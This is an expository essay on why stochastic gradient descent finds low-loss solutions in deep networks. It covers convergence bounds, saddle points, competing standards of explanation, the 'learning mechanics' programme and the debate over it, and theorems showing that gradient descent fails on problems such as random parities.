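# Why stochastic gradient descent finds low-loss solutions in deep networks, and what would count as an explanation

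## What stochastic gradient descent does and why its success is surprising

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a method for fitting a model's parameters to data. Training starts from random parameter values. A computer measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a few randomly chosen examples and calculates which small change to the parameters would reduce that error fastest. It makes the change, then repeats the process thousands or millions of times. Almost all deep neural networks, from image classifiers to large language models, are trained with SGD or a close variant.

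Optimization theory gives no general reason to expect SGD to work on deep networks. A network's error may have local minima, where every small change to the parameters increases the error even though much better settings exist elsewhere. SGD uses only the local slope, so it could get stuck in one. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, described finding the best parameters for a deep network as intractable, and thought it "remarkable" that anyone can do anything useful with such models. A decade later, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, still wrote that networks optimize better than classical theory can guarantee or explain.

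### A network as a function of its parameters

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x, such as an image or a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a label or a set of probabilities for the next word. The parameters, θ, are the network's adjustable numbers. The function is a chain of layers. Each layer typically multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of parameters and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations.

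Training needs examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where yᵢ is the right output for xᵢ, and a loss ℓ, a number that measures how far an output is from the right one. The training loss is the average over the examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The population loss is the same average over the whole distribution the examples come from. Nobody can compute it exactly, so practitioners estimate it on examples they kept out of training.

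A network with two parameters is enough to show most of the difficulty. It multiplies its input by a and the result by b, so that f(x) = abx. Give it a single training example with input 1 and target 1, and take half the squared error as the loss:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The output is linear in the input but not in the parameters, because it depends on the product of a and b. Replacing a and b with matrices gives a deep linear network. Theorists have studied these networks for decades because, as Simon and colleagues explain, they keep many of the behaviours of real networks.

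### The update rule

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of partial derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the steepness. Full-batch gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. In the example, the gradient is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). At a = b = 0.5, the loss is 0.281 and both gradient components are −0.375, so a step with η = 0.5 raises both parameters to 0.6875 and lowers the loss to 0.139. Two more steps lower the loss to 0.030 and then 0.001.

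The full gradient is slow to compute on a real dataset because each step requires a pass through all n examples. SGD replaces it with the average gradient over a small random batch. This estimate is noisy but correct on average, and the computation it requires does not grow with n. Bottou and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Each full-batch step takes ten times as much computation as it would on the smaller set and produces the same gradient, while an SGD step takes the same amount of computation on either set. Because the estimate is noisy, a single SGD step can raise the training loss.

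Theorists often remove the step size as well. As η goes to zero, the zigzag of gradient descent becomes a smooth path, called gradient flow, that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The loss never rises along this path, which makes gradient flow easier to analyse than either of the methods that people run.

Developers of large language models now mostly use variants of SGD that rescale the gradient before each step, the best known of which is Adam. For example, in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained the hidden-layer matrices of their language models with Muon, a newer method, and the other parameters with Adam. In discussions of why deep learning works, "SGD" therefore often means gradient-based training in general.

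### What the descent lemma guarantees

A gradient describes the surface only at one point, so any guarantee about a step of finite length needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Call a loss β-smooth if, between any two points, its gradient changes by at most β times the distance between them. The descent lemma, which Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves in a few lines of calculus, then bounds the loss after any move d:

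L(θ + d) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·d + (β/2)‖d‖²

The middle term is the change in loss predicted from the slope at θ, and the last term is the most that curvature can raise the loss above that prediction. For a gradient step, d = −η∇L(θ), the loss therefore falls by at least η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L(θ)‖², which is at least (η/2)‖∇L(θ)‖² when η is no larger than 1/β.

The example shows how cautious the lemma's guarantee is. Along the diagonal from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) the curvature never exceeds 2, so β = 2 works there and η = 0.5 is just small enough. No single β works for the whole plane, because the curvature grows without limit far from the origin, but the lemma needs the bound only along the step. It guarantees that the first step lowers the loss by at least 0.070, while the actual fall is 0.142.

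Adding up the falls gives the standard theorem for full-batch gradient descent. A loss that starts at L(θ₀) and cannot go below zero has only L(θ₀) to lose, so the gradient cannot stay large for ever. Among the first T points on the path, at least one satisfies

‖∇L(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2L(θ₀)/(ηT)

The result is weaker for random batches. Bottou and colleagues prove that with a fixed step size, the bound on the average squared gradient levels off at a value proportional to the step size and to the variance of the noise. The step size has to shrink during training for the bound to reach zero.

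These conclusions show only that the path reaches points where the gradient is close to zero, and the loss can still be high at such points. In the example, the squared length of the gradient is 2(a² + b²)L(a, b). This is small where the loss is small, but it is also small wherever a and b are both close to zero, and the loss there is about ½.

A loss is convex if, along the straight line between any two parameter settings, it never rises above the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. A convex surface is shaped like a single bowl or trough, so every flat point on it has the lowest possible loss. Weissmann proves that on a smooth convex loss that has a minimum, gradient descent with a small enough step comes within c/k of the lowest value after k steps, for some constant c. Deep networks do not have convex losses. The loss in the example isn't convex either, because (1,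 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss while the origin, halfway between them, has a loss of ½.

### Saddle points, local minima and curvature

The gradient can vanish at several kinds of point on a non-convex surface. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, helps distinguish them because its eigenvalues are the surface's curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. In the example, the eigenvalues at the origin are −1 along the diagonal a = b and +1 along the diagonal b = −a. The origin is a saddle point because the loss falls along the first diagonal and rises along the second.

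Gradient descent can converge to the saddle point at a = b = 0. Suppose it starts at a = 0.5, b = −0.5, where the loss is 0.781. Everywhere on the line b = −a, the gradient points along the line, so the path never leaves it. With η = 0.5, the first step leads to (0.1875, −0.1875). Each later step roughly halves both numbers, and the loss approaches ½.

If b starts at −0.499 instead, the sum a + b starts at 0.001, whereas before it was exactly zero. Near the saddle, each step multiplies this sum by about 1.5. The loss stays within 0.01 of ½ from the second step to the twelfth, then drops to about 0.001 by the twentieth.

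The noise of random batches would not supply such a push in this network, because the gradient on any single example (x, y) is x(abx − y) times the vector (b, a), which on the line b = −a also points along the line. The random starting point keeps the run from getting stuck, since it has probability zero of landing exactly on the line. Weissmann cites the general theorem that, under suitable regularity assumptions and with small constant steps, gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle, meaning one whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. The theorem sets no limit on how long the escape takes. In this example, making the initial offset a thousand times smaller adds only about 17 steps, but that figure is specific to this saddle.

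A spurious local minimum is worse, because a small nudge does not help there. It is a point whose loss is higher than the lowest attainable, although no nearby point is lower. Weissmann proves a "capture theorem" for isolated local minima: if the loss keeps falling and the path can settle only where the gradient is zero, a path that comes close enough to such a minimum stays near it and converges to it. The example has no spurious local minima, since its gradient is zero only at the origin and on the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero. For a large network with an arbitrary dataset, the definitions do not rule out spurious local minima, or long flat stretches where the descent lemma guarantees almost no progress.

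The example's minima form a curve because it has two parameters and only one training example to fit. Such a network is overparameterized, meaning it has enough parameters to fit its training examples exactly in many ways. Poggio Lab's *Deep Learning Theory* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents a general version, which Y. Cooper proved in 2018. For an overparameterized network with smooth activation functions and squared loss, the lowest loss is zero, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data, and the parameter settings that attain it form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of examples. For a network with a billion parameters and a million examples, the surface of minima would have 999 million dimensions. The loss is constant along such a surface, but the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue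 of the Hessian, can vary, as it does along ab = 1.

Because so many solutions exist, the success of stochastic gradient descent is less surprising than it would be if there were only one. But their number does not fully explain it, because even an enormous set of solutions can be hard to reach by going downhill from a given starting point.

### Three separate questions

*A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* (2025), an introduction to the mathematical theory of deep learning, warns newcomers that "understanding deep learning" is too vague a goal to pursue all at once. Discussions of why SGD works often conflate three things that can occur separately.

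One question is why the loss becomes low. For the two-parameter network, a few lines of algebra show that small enough steps starting away from the line b = −a lead to the curve ab = 1. The rest of the evidence here concerns the same question for deep networks. SGD can reach a low loss only if some setting of the parameters achieves one, and whether such a setting exists depends on the architecture and the data rather than on SGD.

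Another question is why the solution generalizes, or works on new examples. Every point with ab = 1 gives the function f(x) = x. This function is right about every new input if the true rule behind the data is y = x, but wrong about almost all of them if the rule is y = x², even though the training loss is zero in both cases. In larger networks, different minima can give different functions, so generalization also depends on which minimum training reaches. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) compared a convolutional network, whose layers apply the same small filter all over an image, with a fully connected network that can represent every function the convolutional one can. Both reached nearly zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new ones. An explanation of low training error alone would apply to both networks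 and would not account for this difference.

The remaining question is what the trained network computes, and by what internal steps. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same outputs, but the activation between the two layers is twice as large in one setting as in the other. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this question by looking for the features and algorithms inside trained networks. In principle, one could fully understand the algorithm in a network's weights without knowing why gradient descent found it, or the reverse.

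### When each example appears only once

Low training loss is most clearly distinct from good performance on new data when training makes many passes, or epochs, through a fixed dataset. If every batch instead contains only examples not yet used in training, its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss, so SGD descends the population loss directly. Bottou and colleagues point out that a single pass through a finite dataset, sampled without replacement, can be viewed as optimizing either the training loss or the population loss until the examples run out. When examples are not reused, explaining why the loss becomes low largely explains why the network does well on new examples from the same source, but leaves open how well it does on data from a different source.

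Nakkiran and colleagues study generalization by splitting the test error of an ordinary network into the error of an identical network that gets fresh examples at every step, plus the gap between the two. To measure the gap, they generated about six million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, and trained networks either on 50,000 of the images for 100 epochs or on 5 million of them in a single pass. The two versions ended with similar errors on new images; across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the difference was often within 3 percentage points. Their claim that the gap is small covers image classification, and only until the ordinary network has nearly fitted its training set. Where the claim holds, how fast a network learns from fresh data largely determines how well it generalizes when trained on reused data. Theory does not yet explain that speed for deep networks.

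Much language-model pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, has been close to the single-pass case. Nakkiran and colleagues described the language models GPT-3 and T5 as underparameterized, meaning that they had far too much text to fit exactly. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that dropout, the random switching-off of activations that engineers long used against overfitting, made single-pass models worse, which is a practical sign of the same thing. "Low" loss also means something different here, because text is not fully predictable and even the best possible model has a loss above zero.

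The supply of text grows more slowly than the models, however, and developers increasingly repeat it. Chai and Xiong found that in a second epoch, a repeated token (a word or piece of a word) was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs; with 300, this took about ten. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), training loss kept falling with more epochs, but the loss on held-out text eventually began to rise.

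## What would count as an explanation

A good answer to "why does SGD work?" depends on which failure the asker expected. SGD could have stopped at a high loss, needed more steps than any computer can take, or succeeded only on some kinds of data. A fact that rules out one of these failures may not rule out the others.

### The contrast behind the question

Sanjeev Arora, in the lecture slides *Opening the black box*, lists as the first mystery of deep learning that gradient descent quickly brings the training loss to zero on a non-convex surface. Sun (2020), in *Optimization for deep learning*, also finds it intriguing that the problem is tractable, and thinks that explaining why might show which other problems are tractable. Arora makes two claims, that the loss reaches zero and that it does so quickly, and the first could be true without the second.

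A longer version of the two-parameter network, f(x) = w₁w₂⋯w_L x, shows how. The single training example still has input 1 and target 1, and every parameter starts at 0.5. The parameters then stay equal throughout training. If w is their common value, each component of the gradient is (w^L − 1)w^(L−1), which is never zero between 0 and 1, so gradient descent with small steps always approaches zero loss. But the starting gradient roughly halves with every added parameter. With a step size of 0.02, bringing the loss below 0.01 takes about 1,600 steps for ten parameters, 730,000 for twenty and 360 billion for forty. A proof that gradient descent cannot get stuck here would be correct but would not explain why anyone could train such a network. The starting point matters much more. If every parameter starts at 0.9, the twenty-parameter network needs only about 25 steps.

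Whether a low loss requires natural data rather than arbitrary targets depends on which loss is meant. Experimenters have randomly shuffled the labels of standard image datasets and found that large networks still fit the training set. A network large enough to memorize can therefore reach a low training loss without natural structure in the labels. That structure is necessary when every example is new, since with random labels nothing learned from one example helps with the next. Simon and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out a single strategy that generalizes on completely arbitrary data, and infer that deep learning must exploit features shared by the datasets on which it succeeds. Regularity alone isn't enough, since gradient descent fails on some targets that follow a simple rule.

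High dimension alone cannot answer these questions, though people often say that networks have so many parameters that there is always a way down. For example, consider a sum of d functions, one for each parameter, where each function has two equally wide valleys, one deeper than the other. The sum has 2^d local minima, only one of which is global. Gradient descent from a random start settles each parameter separately, so it finds the global minimum with probability 2^(−d), which is less than one in 10³⁰ for a hundred parameters. Arora concludes that no fruitful theory is possible for a fully general non-convex function. An explanation has to use something specific to neural networks, the data or the initialization.

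### Four standards

Theorists also disagree about what form an answer should take. Some want a theorem that, for a given class of networks and datasets, distribution of starting points and step size, the loss will fall below a stated level within a stated number of steps, at least with high probability. Nobody then needs to check a run that meets the assumptions. But a guarantee can be true and explain almost nothing. If an engineer adds enough random noise to each step, the parameters will eventually wander through every part of a bounded region, so the run is certain to reach a low loss at some point. Blind guessing has the same guarantee, and the noisy run resembles real training in neither the time it takes nor the route it follows.

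A quantitative prediction gives a number before the run, such as the loss after a million steps, that can be checked against the measured value. The danger is that such a prediction can be accurate without explaining the result. Developers fit a power law to the losses of small language models and extrapolate it to a large one, often accurately. Yet according to Simon and colleagues, no existing framework can robustly derive the exponents of these laws from first principles in realistic settings. The fitted curve predicts how far the loss will fall, but it doesn't explain why the loss falls or show where the pattern will break. Dziugaite, a researcher interviewed in *Communications of the ACM*, drew a similar contrast for generalization. She wanted something between testing a model on held-out data, which gives a precise number but is "essentially silent" as an explanation, and theories that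 ignore the details of the data, which do not explain deep learning in practice.

A mechanistic explanation follows a training run from its start to a low loss through intermediate stages that an experimenter can measure or disturb. The escape from the saddle point in the two-parameter network is a complete example. But a mechanism found in a small network may play no part in a large one, and even the right mechanism can lack quantitative predictions. For example, knowing that a network learns coarse distinctions before fine ones is not enough on its own to predict how long training will take.

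Finally, an explanation should correctly account for when training fails. This standard rules out explanations that apply equally well to failed runs. The forty-parameter chain has only one training example, so "the network has more parameters than it needs" is as true of this chain, with its 360 billion steps, as of any network that trains successfully. Practitioners already have good rules for avoiding failure, many found by trial and error, such as not using very large steps or badly scaled starting weights. A list of such rules could separate good runs from bad ones almost perfectly without explaining why the good ones succeed.

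### Bounds for the worst case

Classical learning theory puts guarantees first. Its typical theorem holds for every distribution that the data might come from, however unhelpful. One standard form concerns a countable set of possible functions h, each with a weight P(h), fixed before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples, every h satisfies

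R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Here R̂(h) is the error rate on the training examples and R(h) is the error rate on new ones. The bound is small when h fits the data and had a large weight from the start, which usually means that h is simple. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that long-standing bounds, including this kind, can rigorously characterize the supposedly strange generalization of deep networks. They require a flexible set of functions with a soft preference for the simpler ones that fit.

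If Wilson is right, much of the mystery about generalization goes away, but we still need to explain why training reaches a low loss. The training error R̂(h) appears on the right-hand side of the inequality as a known quantity. The theorem applies to whatever function the training method returns, even one with a high training error.

Convergence theorems from optimization have to supply the missing half. Simon and colleagues recount that, for simple convex models, the two classical theories together gave clean guarantees from the start of training to performance on new data. For deep networks, a guarantee that covers every starting point is usually false, and one that assumes a random start still has to bound how long training takes. Sun writes that classical optimization theory is "far from enough" to explain many of the phenomena seen in deep learning.

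### Arora's case for following the path

In *Is Optimization a sufficient language to understand Deep Learning?*, a talk to a workshop on physics and deep learning, Arora proposed that the value of the loss does not fully capture important things that happen along the path of gradient descent. A theory that covers only how low the loss gets and how fast it gets there would miss them.

One example is matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table, such as viewers' ratings of films. Arora and his co-authors represented the table as a product of several matrices, which is a deep linear network, and trained it by gradient descent on only the known entries. The true table was a 100 × 100 matrix of rank five, meaning it combined only five independent patterns. With 2,000 entries known, infinitely many tables fit those entries perfectly, but products of three or four matrices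 recovered the missing entries much better than products of two. With 5,000 entries known, they all did well.

The difference arises during training. A matrix's singular values measure the strengths of its independent patterns. In a product of N matrices with suitable small starting values, each singular value σ grows at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N) times how much strengthening that pattern would lower the loss. Strong patterns therefore grow faster than weak ones, and more depth increases their advantage. Gradient descent builds up the table a few patterns at a time and stops when the known entries fit. How accurately it fills in the missing entries is a matter of generalization, but the same equation also describes how the training loss falls.

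Another of Arora's examples concerns the step size directly. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale activations so that multiplying the preceding weights by a positive constant changes nothing in the output. For an idealized network in which this holds for all the parameters together, L(cθ) = L(θ), and the gradient at cθ is 1/c times the gradient at θ. Engineers commonly train such networks with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters by a factor ρ = 1 − λη at every step, where λ is a small constant. Now remove the shrinkage. The parameters become larger and their gradients smaller, and a growing step size can compensate exactly. Without momentum, a refinement that carries part of each step over into the next, the schedule is

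ηₜ = ηρ^(−2t−1)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this step size grows about 22,000-fold in 100,000 steps, yet at every stage the network computes the same function as under the ordinary recipe. Arora and Zhiyuan Li also trained modern networks successfully with exponentially growing step sizes. Someone applying the descent lemma with a fixed β would have expected the loss to diverge, because a fixed β doesn't reflect how the surface flattens as the parameters grow.

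Arora concludes from such cases that theorists should work gradually, first explaining how gradient descent reaches zero loss in, say, a three-layer network on a simple dataset, then moving to more complicated cases. He concedes that the evolution of systems with tens of millions of interacting parameters is notoriously hard to analyse mathematically. His examples supply mechanisms and, within their assumptions, exact theorems, but theorists still have to show case by case how far these apply to other networks.

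### Learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors set out a larger programme with some of the same aims. They use the name "learning mechanics" for a theory of training modelled on physics. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and they similarly aim to predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss or the sharpness, without following each parameter. They prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case. In the two-parameter network, a typical starting point is a much better guide than the worst one to what a user will see.

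Simon and colleagues want the theory to have seven properties. It should be fundamental, starting from the update rule and eventually explaining any assumption it makes. It should be mathematical, and predictive in ways that simple, repeatable experiments can check. It should be comprehensive, describing training, internal activations and final weights in a single picture, yet still intuitive. It should be useful to engineers. It should also be humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working.

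Of the four standards, the list includes prediction and mechanism but drops the guarantee. It is less clear about failure. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of the cases they care about. That is reasonable if the theory specifies in advance where it will fail. Otherwise, its defenders could dismiss any failure by calling the case handcrafted afterwards.

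They are optimistic because the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all known exactly, and an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value. They think the problem is hard because these ingredients interact nonlinearly among a huge number of parameters, and because nobody has a simple description of natural data. They point to five kinds of progress: models that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of settings such as the step size, and behaviours common to many different networks.

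They accept that high dimensionality probably helps training reach low loss, but think this principle still needs details. They expect the full answer to depend critically on properties of deep learning and of natural data. They also concede that it remains "fundamentally unclear" why some optimizers work better than others, including why Adam and Muon consistently beat plain SGD on large language models.

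### The dispute over its worth

A critic who reviewed the manifesto soon after it appeared thought it made a better case that some theory exists than that the theory is broad or useful. In the critic's view, the research had so far led mainly to more research of the same kind, which explained phenomena experimenters already knew. The critic granted one clear practical success, rules for carrying the best step size and similar settings over from small models to large ones, but added that toy models or plain experiments could also have produced these rules. Engineers who train large language models had told the critic that the academic theory was of no use to them. The critic also thought the phrase "a scientific theory of deep learning" was too broad, because a theory of aggregates would not reveal which algorithm a particular network had learned.

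Days later, the same critic partly withdrew the criticism. The critic had remembered the scaling rules as the achievement of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, but on rereading the literature found that Yang had built on earlier work about how signals travel through very wide networks with random weights. The critic accepted that this was a tradition in which results accumulated and led to predictions that experiments confirmed. The critic still thought the field was far from fulfilling its stronger ambitions, which were to explain why trained networks generalize, why particular architectures work and which features networks learn.

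The retraction is only a partial answer to the charge that the field explains things only afterwards. A rule for choosing a large model's step size from experiments on small ones makes a real prediction, because it can turn out wrong. But it predicts which settings are best without explaining why good settings lead to a low loss. Simon and colleagues themselves note that the theory behind the rule holds in the limit of infinite width and does not fully account for how well the rule works at ordinary widths.

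Their manifesto also answers the objection that decades of theory have failed. It replies that deep learning's practical success is recent and has given theorists new phenomena to measure, and that major sciences usually took decades too. It accepts that large language models are too complicated to explain from first principles soon, and expresses hope for local theories of their parts in the meantime. In response to some sceptics who hold that behaviour is what matters, it proposes a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology and the study of behaviour its psychology. It also predicts that human scientists, working with AI, will stay central to progress on the theory, though this is not an argument about what the theory can explain.

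The objection most relevant to low loss is that the explanation lies in the data, so theorists are studying the wrong thing. Simon and colleagues say that we need theories of both the data and the learner. The no-free-lunch theorem supports them by showing that success requires a match between the two, so well-structured data is not enough without a suitable learner.

### How it could happen and how it does

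Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a mechanism that would produce a phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which describe the mechanism that did produce it. For example, computer simulations have reproduced facts about the history of the Anasazi, a people of the American Southwest. The simulations explain that history only if the simulated agents interact as the real people did.

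A theorem about SGD can show one way in which training can succeed without explaining why a particular network reached low loss. Suppose a mathematician proves that gradient descent reaches zero loss in an extremely wide network because the parameters hardly have to move. An experimenter can investigate whether an ordinary network succeeds in the same way by measuring how far its parameters move during training. If they move a long way, the proof is no less valuable as mathematics, but it does not explain that network's low loss.

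Much of the philosophical debate about deep networks concerns whether scientists can use a network to understand the world, such as a disease that the network predicts, rather than why SGD works. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, examines the conditions under which networks can provide such understanding. A philosophy project at the University of Bern distinguishes the lack of a theory of deep learning from the lack of interpretability, which this debate can conflate. The question of why SGD reaches a low loss concerns the missing theory.

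Grimsley is more pessimistic. In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that deep networks are too complex for anyone to state the relevant causal relations between their parts, and that many non-causal kinds of explanation fail too. He blames philosophers' accounts of explanation for these failures. His argument is weaker against explanations of training, because an experimenter can repeat a run with the same data, starting weights and batch order, change only the step size, and see whether the loss still falls. Such an experiment establishes a causal relation without tracing how each parameter influences every other.

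### A checklist

Four sets of questions can test any proposed explanation of low loss:

- For which networks, data and starting points does the guarantee hold, how many steps does it allow, and do real runs meet its assumptions?
- What number did the account predict before the run, and how close was it?
- Which stages of the mechanism has anyone measured in a realistic network, and does the loss stay high when an experimenter blocks one of them?
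- Which runs should fail according to the account, and do those runs fail while the others succeed?

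## Theorems on when gradient descent must fail

For some learning problems, theorists have proved that gradient descent will fail, or even that every fast method will. Any explanation of why gradient descent succeeds on other problems has to account for these failures too.

### Hardness in the worst case

Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that training a network with only two hidden units and one output unit is NP-complete, where training means deciding whether any setting of the weights fits every example in a given dataset. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find them, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that training stays hard even if a network of the same design produced the labels, which guarantees that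 a perfect fit exists.

The theorem rules out only a fast method that works on every dataset, including those built to encode a difficult puzzle, so it is consistent with SGD's everyday success. It also depends on the network being barely large enough to fit the data. With at least as many hidden units as examples, one can usually leave the hidden layer's weights at random values and find the remaining weights by solving linear equations.

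Extra units make the training loss easier to reduce, but the population loss can still be hard to reduce. A network of moderate size can compute any function that a fast program can, including functions that cryptographers design to look random to anyone without the key. If gradient descent always found the best weights, it could learn such a function from examples and break the code. Abbe and colleagues point out that gradient descent must therefore sometimes fail to find the best weights if secure cryptography is possible.

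Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, objects that such proofs rely on artificial constructions quite unlike the problems on which networks succeed. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) explains that many of the proofs are also "distribution-free", meaning they don't show that learning is hard for any particular distribution of inputs. Later proofs fix the distribution, for instance to uniformly random bits, and the best-known hard problem of this kind is parity.

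### Parity

In the parity problem, each input is a string of d random bits, and the label depends on a secret subset of positions that is the same for every input. The label is −1 if the bits in those positions include an odd number of ones and +1 otherwise. The learner sees inputs with their labels and has to predict the labels of new inputs. There are 2^d possible subsets, each with its own parity function.

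Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess with one wrong bit is therefore right half the time, the same as a guess with every bit wrong, so the learner can't use accuracy to tell how close a guess is.

Yet the problem is easy to solve by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown subset. For 30 bits, about 40 examples almost always determine the subset, and a computer can find it at once. A network with one modest hidden layer can also represent any parity. So if training fails, the cause is not a lack of information or too small a network.

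In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network on random parities. The network had one hidden layer, whose width was ten times the number of input bits. The task became harder as they added bits, and at around 30 bits the accuracy did not rise above chance in any reasonable time.

### Why the gradient says almost nothing about the target

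Their explanation takes a few lines. Let h be the target function, and take half the squared error as the loss, averaged over all inputs. Write g(x) for the gradient of the network's output f(x; θ) with respect to its parameters. Then

∇L_h(θ) = E[f(x; θ) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)]

Only the second term depends on the target h. For parameter j, this term is the correlation between h and a function gⱼ that depends only on the network.

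The average product of two different parities is zero, and the average product of a parity with itself is one. Parities therefore behave like perpendicular vectors of length one. The squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its squared length, so

Σₕ E[h(x) gⱼ(x)]² ≤ E[gⱼ(x)²]

Now add these inequalities over all parameters and divide by the number of targets, N. If G² is the average of ‖g(x)‖², the variance of the gradient across targets satisfies

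Var ≤ G²/N

For 30 bits, N is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that identifies the target typically has a size of at most 2^(−15)G, or about G/33,000. Early in training, the gradient on a single example has a size of about G, so averaging over a batch of B examples leaves noise of about G/√B. For the noise to be as small as this signal, the batch would need about a billion examples, as many as there are different inputs. At 60 bits, the signal is at most 2^(−30)G, which is also too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, whose precision is about one part in 2²⁴.

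The derivation assumes nothing about the architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not help. It also does not rely on bad local minima. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that the target must be chosen at random from a large set, because a designer who knows the parity in advance can build it into the network.

### Statistical queries

The variance bound applies at one point on the loss surface, but a training run visits many. To cover whole runs, theorists use the statistical query model, in which the learner never sees individual examples and gets information only through queries. For each query, it chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all inputs, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Each component of a full gradient is the answer to one such query, provided the gradients stay within that range.

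The perpendicular-vector argument shows that at most 1/τ² parities would change the answer to any one query by more than τ. The same reply is acceptable for all the others, so the reply doesn't distinguish between them. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.01, each reply eliminates at most 10,000 of about 10³⁰ parities, so the learner needs around 10²⁶ queries. A network with a billion parameters that gets a billion answers at every step would still need about 10¹⁷ steps.

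Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it uses information from individual examples that averaging removes. SGD also uses individual examples, at least when its batches are small. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) therefore points out that the variance argument does not prove that SGD fails on parity, since the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

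### A network that runs another algorithm

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, turned this loophole into a theorem. If any efficient algorithm can learn a class of targets from examples, then SGD on a suitable network can learn it too, in a polynomial number of steps and with almost the same accuracy. The network simulates the algorithm. Some of its weights serve as memory, other parts form a circuit that computes the algorithm's next step, and each SGD update writes the result into memory. The initial weights are far from random, but they do not depend on which target in the class is correct.

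By contrast, Abbe and Sandon prove that full gradient descent fails on parities of n bits, for large n, if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps and each update includes random noise with a variance of at least 2^(−n/10). The theorem also assumes limits on the size of the network, the step size and the range of the gradients. Noise this small would not hinder Gaussian elimination if it were added to the labels, but it hinders gradient descent because the signal in the gradient is even smaller. Without noise, a designer could start parts of the network exactly at a local maximum, where a tiny difference in the gradient grows with every step, as the offset of 0.001 did near the saddle in the two-parameter example.

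Abbe and colleagues found that precision is the decisive factor in the two theorems, although random batches appear to be. Suppose the computer limits each gradient component to the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to a multiple of ρ. In a batch of b examples, each example's gradient has weight 1/b in the average. If ρ is below 1/(8b), a specially built network can still recover a single example from the rounded average, and SGD can again emulate any learner. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than statistical queries can. Their theorems do not settle the cases in between.

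The emulation works for batches of up to 31 examples when ρ = 2^(−8), and up to about two million when ρ = 2^(−24). Full-batch gradient descent on m examples involves no random sampling, but it can also emulate any method that uses those examples if ρ is below 1/(8m).

These emulations are purely how-possibly results. They do not explain why ordinary networks succeed, because an ordinary network starts from random weights and contains no such circuit. They do mean that any proof SGD cannot learn parity must assume something about the network, its starting weights or the precision of its gradients. For noisy full gradient descent with random starting weights, Abbe and Sandon's negative result extends from a random parity to any particular typical one, because the weights have the same distribution for every bit.

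### Neither a benign target nor benign inputs are enough

Parity is a strange target, but Shamir found that a mild condition on the target alone, or on the inputs alone, is not enough to exclude every case where gradient descent fails.

For the first condition, he fixed a simple target, a small network that adds up a few hidden units and clips the sum to lie between 0 and 1. Its weight vectors can be random, as long as none is a linear combination of the others. He considered algorithms whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs are stretched or rotated. He proved that no efficient algorithm of this type can learn the target on every input distribution, assuming that a well-studied problem about logical formulas is hard. Stretching the inputs can make a difficult target look like the simple one, so an algorithm of this type that could learn the simple target on every distribution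 could also learn the difficult ones.

Standard gradient descent is not of this type, but it becomes so if engineers first rescale the data to have equal variance in every direction, as they often do. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) gives a hardness result for two-layer networks that covers all efficient algorithms, not just those of this type.

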